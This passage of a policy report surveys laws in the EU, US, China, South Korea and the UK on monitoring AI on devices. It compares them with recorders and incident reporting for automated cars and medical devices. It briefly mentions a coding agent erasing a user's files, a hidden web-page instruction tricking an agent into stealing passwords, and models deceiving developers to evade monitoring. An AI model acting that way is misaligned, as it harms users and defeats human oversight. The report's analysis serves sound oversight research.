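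Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must normally report within 15 days after they or the deployer become aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

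Because these periods start with awareness, they don't require anyone to discover an incident quickly. If the recruitment agent unlawfully rejected older applicants for eight months before anyone noticed, the 15 days would start after those eight months. Article 72 should make such a delay less likely, but the Act sets no deadline for providers to find a fault.

### Why most agents on personal devices are not high-risk

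The AI Act has no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that the duties that apply to an agent depend on its field, its task and whose rights it affects. In their survey of common uses, a recruitment agent is high-risk, while an accounting agent becomes high-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness. Normally, only the transparency duties of Article 50 apply to a coding agent, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI.

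One of the two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act is through a use listed in Annex III. The annex lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. It doesn't list tidying folders or writing software, so an agent that can erase a whole disk may not be subject to the duties that apply to one that ranks job applicants. Codex on Matt Shumer's Mac would very probably have been outside the high-risk rules for this reason.

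An AI system can also be high-risk through product safety law. This applies if the system is a product on the list of regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent safety assessment. Phones and most laptops are on the list as radio equipment. But under the amended Article 6, AI used solely for convenience or user assistance isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The article also excludes products that need an independent assessment only because of risks such as radio interference. A phone assistant that summarises messages is therefore unlikely to be high-risk. Medical devices and cars are different because they have their own safety rules.

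The Act exempts purely personal activity, so private users have no duties as deployers, whatever system they use. This exemption doesn't cover the provider. Open-source developers have their own exemption, but they lose it if they put a high-risk system on the market.

An ordinary agent can become high-risk if someone changes its purpose. If a small company takes a general-purpose agent and sets it to screen job applications, Article 25 may make that company the provider, with all the provider's duties. The original developer normally has to provide information and technical access, unless it clearly said that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the small company might have to keep logs and review performance using only what it can observe from outside the model.

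The Commission has limited power to classify personal agents as high-risk. It can add uses to Annex III, and when it does, it must consider how autonomously a system acts and whether people can reverse the outcome. Both criteria fit an agent that deletes files well. However, any new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas, so a general category for agents that control a personal computer would probably need new legislation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and found no need for immediate changes.

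One further rule applies to AI systems outside the high-risk category. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans selling systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless reasonable safeguards are in place. The preamble to the Omnibus mentions filters that act while the system runs and tools for detecting abuse, but only as possible safeguards, and says that measures will differ for open-source releases. The maker of an image app that runs on a phone might therefore install a real-time filter to comply, but the filter would only need to cover this kind of material.

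### When the duties begin

Most duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponed duties include those on logs, human oversight and deployers' monitoring. The European Parliament and Council of the EU say the delay was needed mainly because technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the Act were behind schedule.

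Sources disagree about whether the duties to review performance and report incidents have also been delayed. When the law firm Pinsent Masons described the planned delay in May 2026, it included monitoring and incident reporting among the high-risk rules. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, states that Articles 72 and 73 have applied to AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026.

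Digital Policy Alert is right about the wording of the amended Article 113. The whole Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions, and for high-risk systems the exception covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It does not cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in Chapter IX. For AI in regulated products, the change seems to have brought the duties in those articles forward. The original Act had delayed the classification of such systems "and the corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the Omnibus removed that phrase.

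Articles 72 and 73 may not yet apply to anyone, because the definition of a high-risk system is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. An Annex III system sold in October 2026 would therefore be exempt from all the high-risk rules, including both articles, at least until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

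The most defensible reading is that Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since August 2026 but cover few, if any, systems before December 2027. The deadline for guidance on monitoring plans fits this reading, since it falls three months before December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, when it wrote, the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports and several countries had not appointed their authorities. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, a cautious provider would report a serious incident.

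The exemption for older systems could last a long time. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, another law firm's summary, stresses that the exemption depends on when the first unit reached the market. A manufacturer that sells one unit of a system just before the deadline can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. How this applies to an agent that receives a new AI model every few months is less clear. A new model could well count as a significant change, but the amended Act doesn't specify this.

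### The most capable models, and the fines

The AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to provide technical documentation and information for companies that build on their models, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

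The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate other models. Models small enough for a phone usually fall far below this threshold. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 7 × 10²³ operations, or one-fourteenth of the threshold.

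If an agent on a laptop calls a large remote model, the model's developer may have to report a serious incident under the EU AI Act, even if the agent isn't high-risk. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property but doesn't say whether deleted files count. The reporting duty doesn't require the developer to monitor the laptop. A voluntary code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes monitoring after release but doesn't prescribe a monitor on each user's device.

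The Omnibus made the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. That should include Codex and Claude Code. The AI Office can investigate such products and enforce the duties that apply to them, but it can't use this power to create a monitoring duty that isn't in the Act.

Under Article 99, a provider or deployer that breaches its main high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", the lower figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Article 101 sets the same general maximum for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to impose those fines since 2 August 2026.

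Article 99's list of duties that carry this fine doesn't include Articles 72 and 73. But it does include a provider's duty to have a quality management system, which must cover both review and incident reporting. For products that the AI Office supervises, the Omnibus allows fines at this level for a breach of any applicable provision.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, a product security law, covers far more devices than the high-risk rules do. It applies to manufacturers that commercially supply hardware or software in the EU, including software that is free of charge, if the product connects to a device or network. This includes phones, laptops, doorbell cameras and commercial coding agents. The Act excludes cars and medical devices because they have their own rules. It also excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

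Annex I requires products, where their risk assessment makes it relevant, to provide security information by recording and monitoring "relevant internal activity", including access to data and changes to data, services or functions. Users must be able to opt out. The main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless they are substantially modified.

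This is the closest general EU law comes to a monitoring duty for personal devices, and it covers monitoring as well as logging. A coding agent constantly changes data, so its manufacturer may well have to record some of those changes. But the Act doesn't mention a baseline of normal AI behaviour, an alarm or a time limit. A manufacturer could plausibly comply by recording logins, permission changes and access to sensitive files, without checking whether each deletion fits the user's request.

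The link to security also narrows the duty. If a hidden instruction on a web page tricks an agent into stealing passwords, that is an attack on the product, and a record of the theft is clearly relevant. Shumer's loss involved no attacker, so it is less clear that the duty would cover it. Annex I requires products to protect stored data from changes the user hasn't authorised, which a lawyer might argue includes a mistaken deletion. That argument would be harder for someone who had given the agent full access, and no court can have tested it because the duty doesn't apply until 2027.

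Manufacturers already have reporting duties, which started on 11 September 2026. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe security incident has affected it, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These limits are much shorter than the AI Act's 15 days, but they too start only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem.

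Standards could eventually determine how much of an agent's activity a device has to record. Nannini and colleagues report that the standards body ETSI is drafting 17 standards for particular products, including operating systems. The operating system standard could affect an AI monitor more than any rule for a single app.

### United States: federal agencies and voluntary commitments

The US has no general federal statute that makes private companies monitor AI on devices. The Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. National security systems are exempt.

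Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt minimum practices for these systems. They must carry out ongoing monitoring, with testing and periodic human review to find harmful effects and changes in performance. They must also arrange human oversight and suitable fail-safes, and stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum sets no deadline in seconds or minutes for detecting a fault, and it doesn't apply to a private company using the same software.

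NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations monitor how an AI system behaves in operation and plan for incidents, recovery and shutdown. The framework is voluntary, so a company can follow all, some or none of it. It would have more force if a contract or another law referred to it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so nobody could sue a company simply for failing to monitor its agents. Its commitments also concern how the companies govern themselves rather than the recording of what happens on a customer's laptop.

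### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not harms such as the deletion of a photo collection. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and clearly increases the risk of catastrophe.

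New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers of the most advanced models and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws give developers a reason to monitor their own systems, since they must report the incidents they discover. Neither requires developers to collect telemetry from users' devices.

An amendment to Illinois employment law, effective 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination. It also requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring or promotion. Employers may need to review the results to be sure they comply, but the law doesn't specify a log or a live monitor.

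California and New York require something close to real-time detection for companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm. New York's law, in force since November 2025, explicitly requires reasonable efforts to detect such messages. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to prevent the chatbot from producing content that encourages self-harm.

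These laws show that legislators can require checks during a conversation when they want to prevent a specific danger. The signs of that danger are also fairly easy to describe in advance, which isn't true of anomalies in general.

State AI laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. The order doesn't repeal the laws, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress decides otherwise.

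### China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China imposes the broadest duties to monitor systems while they are running. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a category that includes most online services, to monitor and record the state of their networks and any security incidents, and to keep the logs for at least six months. Its rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to check users' inputs and the system's outputs, automatically or by hand. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to stop illegal content when they discover it, correct the model and report it.

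The Chinese rules mainly concern network security and prohibited content, so a provider that filters political or violent text has no particular reason to detect an agent deleting the wrong folder. They are also written for services with an operator, so it is much less clear how they apply when someone downloads a model and runs it offline.

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Developers of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. Businesses that supply "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, energy and hiring, must arrange human supervision and keep documents on their safety measures. The Act doesn't specify how quickly incidents must be detected or require software on the user's device. The government has promised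 a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Its product security rules, in force since 29 April 2024, require makers of consumer devices that connect to a network to avoid easily guessed default passwords, provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long security updates will continue. The rules cover phones but exempt most laptops and desktop computers. They don't require any record of what a device or its AI has done.

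### What the laws require, and what is absent

| Law | Who must comply | Log | Review or report | Real-time detection | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and professional users | Yes, kept for at least six months | Both | People must be able to detect anomalies; no automatic alarm or time limit | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; review and reports formally since 2 August 2026 |
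| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Model developers | No log of use on devices | Incident reports | No | 2 August 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products and software | Security-related activity, with an opt-out | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Monitoring of security-related activity; no time limit | 11 December 2027; reports since 11 September 2026 |
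| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | No set format | Ongoing monitoring and periodic review | No time limit | April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | No log of use on devices | Incident reports | No | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | No log of use on devices | Incident reports | No | 1 January 2027 |
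| New York and California companion laws | Operators of companion chatbots | No general log | California: annual reports from July 2027 | Signs of suicide or self-harm | November 2025 and January 2026 |
| Illinois employment law | Employers | No | No explicit duty | No | 1 January 2026 |
| Chinese network and AI rules | Network operators and AI service providers | Network logs, kept for at least six months | Reports of illegal content | Security incidents and prohibited content | In stages since 2017 |
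| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest systems; suppliers of high-impact AI | Safety documents | Risk management and incident response | Incident monitoring, with no time limit | 22 January 2026 |
| UK product security rules | Makers of connected consumer devices | No | Contact for reporting flaws | No | 29 April 2024 |

As of October 2026, none of these laws places a general duty on developers, device makers, employers or private users to monitor AI on devices for anomalies in real time. None requires the maker of a phone or operating system to give an independent AI monitor the access it would need. None yet requires anyone to log the commands of an ordinary coding agent on a private laptop. The Cyber Resilience Act may require part of such a log from December 2027, but the user will be able to switch the logging off.

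## Where is monitoring of AI in products already compulsory?

Makers of automated cars and medical devices already have monitoring duties that laptop makers do not. In the EU, a car with automated lane keeping must have a recorder that logs when the system is driving. Makers of driverless vehicles and medical devices must also collect data on how their products perform and report serious failures. Most of these duties concern logs and reviews after sale, but the lane-keeping rules also require the car to check itself for faults while it drives.

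### The recorder in an automated car

*UN Regulation No 157* (2021) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without further commands from the driver. It was issued by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules also apply in many countries outside Europe. The original text allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

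Each car needs a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, usually shortened to DSSAD. This recorder makes an entry when:

- the driver switches the system on, or control returns to the driver, including how that happened (a button, the steering wheel or a pedal);
- the system asks the driver to take over, including the reason;
- the system starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to stop the car because the driver hasn't responded;
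- the car detects a collision;
- the system or the car develops a severe fault;
- the system changes lanes or abandons a lane change, in versions that can do so.

Each entry contains the event, its date and time to the second, and the reason for it, if there is one. The recorder also stores the software version. According to an estimate in a note to the regulation, 2,500 entries cover about six months of use. The driver can't switch on automated lane keeping unless the recorder is working.

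The recorder doesn't store camera images, the system's guesses about what it saw, or its reasons for choosing a movement. If the car mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes harder than 5 metres per second squared, this counts as an emergency manoeuvre under the regulation. The recorder then logs when the manoeuvre began and ended, but not the mistake that caused it. If the car brakes more gently, there may be no entry.

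These omissions follow from the recorder's purpose. According to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the UN working group mainly wanted data for evaluating safety and establishing when the automated system was in control, though it accepted that others might use the data to settle liability. Investigators use a separate event data recorder to find out what happened physically in a crash. It stores speed, braking and similar measurements from the last few seconds. UN Regulation 160, available on EUR-Lex, requires this recorder to store sensor failures too, so that investigators can distinguish a broken sensor from an uneventful reading.

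A different part of Regulation 157 comes closest to requiring real-time anomaly detection. The lane-keeping system must check itself for failures at all times and confirm that it is performing properly, for example by verifying that its sensors can detect objects as far away as the manufacturer claims. When it finds a fault, it must either stop the car or ask the driver to take over. However, the check can be part of the driving system rather than an independent monitor, and it wouldn't necessarily detect that the system had confidently misread a shadow.

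### Reports from vehicles already on the road

The EU has separate rules for fully automated vehicles, which need no driver. They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves in chosen car parks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers, after approval, to collect data from the vehicles and elsewhere as evidence of how safely the system performs on the road ("in-service monitoring"). They must also give the authorities data demonstrating that safety performance ("in-service reporting"). As adopted in 2022, the regulation required manufacturers to report within one month on problems they needed to fix, and to submit a broader report every year.

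These duties may soon cover many more cars. An amendment that took effect in March 2026 removed the limit on how many vehicles with automated valet parking a manufacturer can get approved, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

UNECE's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for a broader regulation on automated driving. It would require audited safety management throughout the system's life, along with continuous performance monitoring and reporting (UN News, 2026). It isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026, and countries have six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, it will become law at the end of January 2027 for those that accept it.

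The new rules rely heavily on this later monitoring because they contain fewer pass-or-fail tests before sale. They also require more recording. A proposal on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) for the parallel global technical regulation would make the recorder keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after, which could reveal the shadow. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs would let investigators retrieve the data from the car or a server through a publicly available standard interface.

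Officials are still working out what counts as a reportable event, even in this well-developed field. On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed changes that include more measurable classes of occurrence and a recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### One crash, from the car to the regulator

The US has no equivalent approval process, but it requires crash reports. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued by the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, applies to named manufacturers and operators of automated vehicles, and of cars with driver assistance that can steer and control speed at the same time. A well-documented crash from 2023 shows how the reporting system works and how it can fail.

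On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but also hit her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, as it would after a minor bump, and dragged her about six metres.

Under the current order, Cruise would have had to report this crash within five calendar days because it put a pedestrian in hospital. The period starts when the company has notice of the crash, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Notice can come from the car's own data, a news report or a customer's claim. If Cruise had notice on the evening of the crash, the deadline would have been Saturday 7 October, since the order doesn't extend the five-day limit for weekends.

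The automated system counts as engaged if it was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a handover of control just before impact doesn't exempt the company from reporting. If Cruise had learned in November that the injuries were worse than it had reported, it would have had until 15 December to send an update. Minor crashes of automated vehicles go into a monthly report instead.

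In 2023, the first report was due within one day. (The deadline changed to five days in June 2025, according to Mondaq's *DOT and NHTSA Announce Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2025).) Cruise filed its first report on time but left out the dragging, although staff had already seen it on video. California suspended the company's permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds to a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for the false report.

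The car's data were good enough to identify the fault and lead to a correction. But NHTSA received only what the company chose to put in the form, and a shorter deadline did not prevent that. Today, a company that doesn't report fully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order expires in April 2028.

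### What the crash reports miss

NHTSA's first data release, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated vehicles over about ten months. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. That doesn't prove its system was the most dangerous, because Tesla had many such cars on the road and received crash data from them automatically. A manufacturer whose cars don't transmit crash data learns of fewer crashes and so has fewer to report. The order also doesn't require companies to report the distance driven, so crash rates can't be calculated from its data alone. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash with conflicting details.

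Automatically collected data also have gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received data only from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. In August 2025, NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted some reports several months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection.

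A larger gap is that the order covers only crashes. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The school district counted at least 19 cases. None involved a collision, so none required a crash report. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December to correct the software. The monitoring that led to this correction came from cameras that the school district had installed to catch human drivers. NHTSA can investigate incidents without a crash, but someone has to bring them to its attention.

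### Surveillance of medical devices

An AI program that looks for bleeding in brain scans is a medical device, and its maker has duties in both the EU and the US. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a post-market surveillance system that actively gathers data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life. Manufacturers of devices in the higher risk classes must also write regular safety reports, at least once a year for the riskiest devices.

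If the program misses a haemorrhage and the patient dies, the manufacturer must report the incident immediately, and no later than 10 days after learning of it. The limit is 15 days for most other serious incidents and two days for a serious threat to public health. The regulation also requires "trend reporting", which means the manufacturer must tell the authorities about a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects if the rise could affect the balance of benefit and risk. This amounts to anomaly detection across all devices in use, with a baseline the manufacturer sets in its surveillance plan. Gathering enough cases can take months, so trend reporting protects later patients.

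In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would likely cause either if it happened again. They have five working days if protecting the public requires urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days.

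All these deadlines start when someone recognises a possible connection between an incident and the device. That connection is harder to recognise with a diagnostic program than with a car. A car crash leaves visible damage, but when a program misses a haemorrhage, the patient was already ill and the doctor may never learn that the program should have flagged the scan.

### Does the FDA require continuous monitoring of AI devices?

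The FDA doesn't generally require manufacturers to monitor the performance of AI devices continuously. It has recommended this and consulted on how to do it. The binding rules concern incidents and quality management.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending that manufacturers of software with AI functions plan how to monitor its performance after sale. Yoo and Bailey (2025), in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, describe earlier FDA drafts as setting out "clear expectations" for monitoring. But draft guidance isn't binding, and even final FDA guidance normally only recommends an approach.

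On 30 September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to detect changes in the performance of AI devices. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. It acknowledges that developers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as patients and hospitals change. The FDA asked basic questions, such as which measurements companies use, what should trigger a closer look, and how to combine automatic checks with expert review, so it was presumably not about to impose a monitoring standard.

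The main binding change in 2026 was a new quality management regulation, which took effect in February and adopted the international standard ISO 13485. Manufacturers must gather information about their devices after production and use it in their risk management. This requirement applies to devices with or without AI, and it doesn't specify a check for drift or how often to carry one out. The FDA can impose monitoring on a particular device as a condition of its authorisation. The consultation that closed on 1 December 2025 does not appear to have led to a general requirement for AI devices.

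Hospitals may do more than manufacturers have to. The Norwegian Directorate of Health advises them to check that input data are complete, test each new model version on a fixed set of cases, and compare the model's predictions with what happened to patients. Hospitals can make this comparison because they, unlike the owner of a doorbell camera, eventually learn many of the right answers. The directorate also warns that errors in complex AI systems can be hard to detect as they occur.

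### Do medical reports find the problems?

Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI medical devices that the FDA had authorised (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). Sixty of them had been subject to a total of 182 recalls, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The system therefore finds some faults, though early recalls may also mean that testing before sale was too weak.

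The incident reports are less convincing. In a 2025 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Boris Babic and colleagues studied the FDA's database of reports on AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of products accounted for nearly all the reports. It is hard to believe that hundreds of other devices had almost no problems worth reporting. Babic and colleagues concluded that the database was inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices, partly because its forms are better suited to reporting a broken part than a gradual fall in accuracy.

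A widely used sepsis model shows how poor performance can go unnoticed. Epic, which supplies hospital records software, sold a program that warned staff about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had no FDA clearance. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alarms for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A single missed case would not have revealed this, and researchers found it only by comparing the alarms with the outcomes.

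### What made these duties possible

Four conditions help explain why lawmakers could require monitoring of these products: approval before sale, a named manufacturer, defined events and an agreed recorder. These conditions aren't all equally necessary.

| Condition | Automated cars in the EU | Automated cars in the US | Medical devices | General-purpose agent on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Yes | No; makers certify their own cars | Yes, for most AI devices | No |
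| A named company that must answer | Yes | Yes, on a list attached to the order | Yes | Sometimes |
| Defined events | Control changes, faults and collisions | Crashes | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | No |
| An agreed recorder | Yes | Not for the automated system | No | No |

Approval gives a regulator strong enforcement power, because it can keep a car without a recorder off the market. In Britain, for example, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to explain how to download the recorder's data and how long they are kept. But NHTSA doesn't approve cars in advance, and uses its power to investigate defects to get crash reports. To the extent that medical reporting works, it does so without a standard recorder. All these regimes hold a company accountable, and its duty begins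 when a particular event occurs.

A laptop agent from a large developer has a company behind it, as Codex has OpenAI. It is much less clear who would report a failure if a user combined one company's downloaded model with open-source agent software written by volunteers and then changed the instructions.

A more serious difficulty is that AI on devices has no clear equivalent of a collision to trigger a report. A collision is nearly always unwanted, so a regulator can require a report without asking what the driver intended. Deleting 50,000 files may be what the user asked for, so a rule on unauthorised deletions would require someone to establish what the user had authorised.

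The performance of a general-purpose model is also harder to measure, because the model has no fixed task. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about health care. A sepsis model has one task and a known group of patients, so a hospital can expect its accuracy to fall as the patients change, and can measure the fall. A large language model may both summarise notes and translate instructions, and its training data matched neither task.

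Kellogg and colleagues suggest monitoring the abilities that a model uses across many tasks. In their invented example, a hospital uses one model for three kinds of summary. Each kind occasionally omits information, too rarely to stand out, but combining the errors shows that the model fails on very long inputs. The idea could suit agents, since many of their tasks involve deleting files. But it is only a proposal, and it needs an organisation that can pool the results. They acknowledge that staff may adapt a model for their own use without telling the hospital. On private laptops, everyone adapts models without telling an organisation.

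No standard recorder exists for agents, and no standards body has yet decided which events one would have to keep. The car's recorder can be small because engineers agreed on a short list of events that matter. AgentSight captured 521 events during a single prompt-injection attack, so a recorder with room for 2,500 entries would fill up after about five such sessions.

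## Why is there no general duty to monitor AI on devices, and what would one have to settle?

No legislature appears to have debated and rejected a general duty to monitor AI on devices in real time, so there is no official explanation of why no such duty exists. Officials have explained narrower decisions, such as the EU's decision to loosen its rules on monitoring after sale. Engineers and lawyers have described other obstacles, but it is only an inference that these obstacles influenced lawmakers.

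### Little agreement on what to require

A law modelled on the car recorder would need a list of events to record, and specialists in AI monitoring haven't agreed on one. The NIST survey by Rao and colleagues grew from 23 papers to 87. Its three online workshops in April and May 2025 drew 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the reported total is over 250. Two reviewers then sorted the comments and excerpts by theme.

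Participants said that they lacked standards for monitoring and that it was often "unclear what exactly to monitor and how". One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A measurement that suits one use may be worthless in another, which makes it hard to build one monitoring tool for a single company, let alone write one rule for a whole country. Participants also wanted agreed limits on how far a system may depart from its baseline before someone has to act.

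Cost was another obstacle. Participants expected monitoring to be especially expensive for long agent tasks and when a person has to review the results. Qualified staff are also hard to find. According to the papers in the review, activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and timestamps and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify the agent's user.

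The immaturity of the field may be partly a result of having no duty to monitor. One participant said companies need customers who want monitoring, because otherwise nobody will pay for it. Another complained of a lack of requirements, or of incentives more generally, for developers to worry about harm to people. If companies don't monitor because nobody makes them, the field's immaturity can't fully explain why there is no duty.

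The NIST study is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but weaker evidence about lawmakers, because it wasn't designed to ask legislators why they had or hadn't acted. It also doesn't report how many participants shared each complaint.

Missing technical standards can delay a legal duty without preventing it. The clearest documented case of their effect on the law is the EU's AI Act. The EU adopted the Act before the supporting standards existed, then postponed its high-risk rules largely because the standards were late.

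### Rules for products that keep changing

A second explanation is that AI law mostly requires checks when products enter the market, while an agent's risks depend on what happens afterwards. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make this argument about the EU AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before today's agents existed.

Their argument starts with how the Act treats models and systems, as separate objects whose risks someone can assess in advance, mainly from their intended use. But an agent's risks also depend on its tools, its permissions and its surroundings. Suppose a user lets an agent read one folder on Monday and gives it access to the whole disk on Tuesday. The agent is now far more dangerous, but its legal category is probably the same.

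The authorities also receive much of their information before a product goes on sale, and later updates can be periodic reports. A report that is accurate when the company files it may not cover what the agent does a month later.

Responsibility is also divided. The model's developer knows the model best, while the deployer knows how people use the agent. Companies that make the tools an agent calls may fall outside both of the Act's provider categories, so their obligations depend mostly on contracts.

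Gardhouse and colleagues find a similar gap in the rules on human oversight. A provider may specify oversight measures for the deployer, but the Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to implement the more complex ones. A stop button is also of limited use if nobody can specify in advance when to press it.

The Act fits agents badly for this reason, but lawmakers could still add a monitoring duty. Regulators approve automated cars before sale and still require them to check themselves for faults on the road. The Cyber Resilience Act also regulates products when they enter the market, yet it will require many of them to monitor security-related activity while in use. A law that takes effect at the point of sale can therefore require a product to contain a working monitor.

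The high-risk category may also change. Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limited its purpose and excluded high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if those materials suggested that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises its assistant for "any office task" might then have to meet the logging and oversight rules, even if most buyers only use it to tidy folders, but it still wouldn't have to provide automatic real-time detection.

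Enforcement would be difficult in any case. The EU's AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers and economists, and was aiming for 140. It paid senior technical staff between $52,000 and $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. Gardhouse and colleagues therefore argue that better-drafted rules won't be enough without more expertise and equipment.

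### Who controls a log on a personal machine?

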